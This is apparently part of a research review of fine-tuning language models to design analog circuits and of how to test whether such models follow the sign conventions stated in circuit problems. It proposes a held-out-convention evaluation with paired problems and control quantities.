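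*SAFTAC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write netlists for amplifiers and other analog circuits. After supervised fine-tuning, the model received a reward of 1 for a design that met every target, −1 for a netlist that failed a structural check, and 0 for anything else. Its success rate on five types of circuit rose from 27.4% to 71.4%, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. But the dataset's 8,626 tasks come from only 114 netlists, so many test tasks probably closely resemble training tasks.

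Results were uneven on circuit types left out of the training. When the model could revise its design once, its success rate rose from 1.6% to 41.4% on active mixers, but only from 0% to 3.1% on one type of differential amplifier. *TL-GRPO* (2026) describes training a larger Qwen model on eight circuit tasks and holding out four op-amp tasks. The held-out tasks use different component libraries, so they test whether the training carries over to new technology.

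The scores in these design tasks depend on how the circuit behaves. A reversed supply would probably ruin a design, but the model never has to give the sign of a current relative to a direction stated in the prompt. The gains are therefore not evidence that convention errors became rarer.

### Holding out conventions as well as circuits

There seems to be no published study of fine-tuning a model to follow stated conventions in circuit problems. Such a model would need to be tested on new conventions as well as new circuits, because a model trained only on clockwise currents could solve every new clockwise problem and still answer −4 A when the two-mesh problem declares i2 counterclockwise. Training every model on one standard convention wouldn't solve this because, as Ravishankara points out, conventions often apply only to one assignment or instructor.

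A proper test would hold out conventions too. The training problems could vary the directions of the mesh currents but always count absorbed power as positive. Some test problems would then count supplied power as positive, which changes the 20 V source's power from −80 W to +80 W. The results would fall into four groups:

| | Circuits used in training | New circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions used in training | Has the model learned the examples? | Can it analyse a new circuit? |
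| New conventions | Can it follow a new declaration? | Can it do both at once? |

The study would also need two copies of the model trained on the same circuits and the same number of examples, one with a single set of conventions and the other with many. Without this comparison, a general improvement in circuit analysis could be mistaken for an improvement in following conventions.

As in the proposed test with a loaded beam, each problem should appear under two conventions, and the model should get credit only if both answers are right. Checking only that the sign changes would pass a model that gives +4 A for clockwise and −4 A for counterclockwise, even if both answers are wrong. The problems should also include a quantity that the declared convention doesn't affect, such as the 12 V at node A, to expose a model that has learned to reverse every sign whenever it sees an unusual convention.
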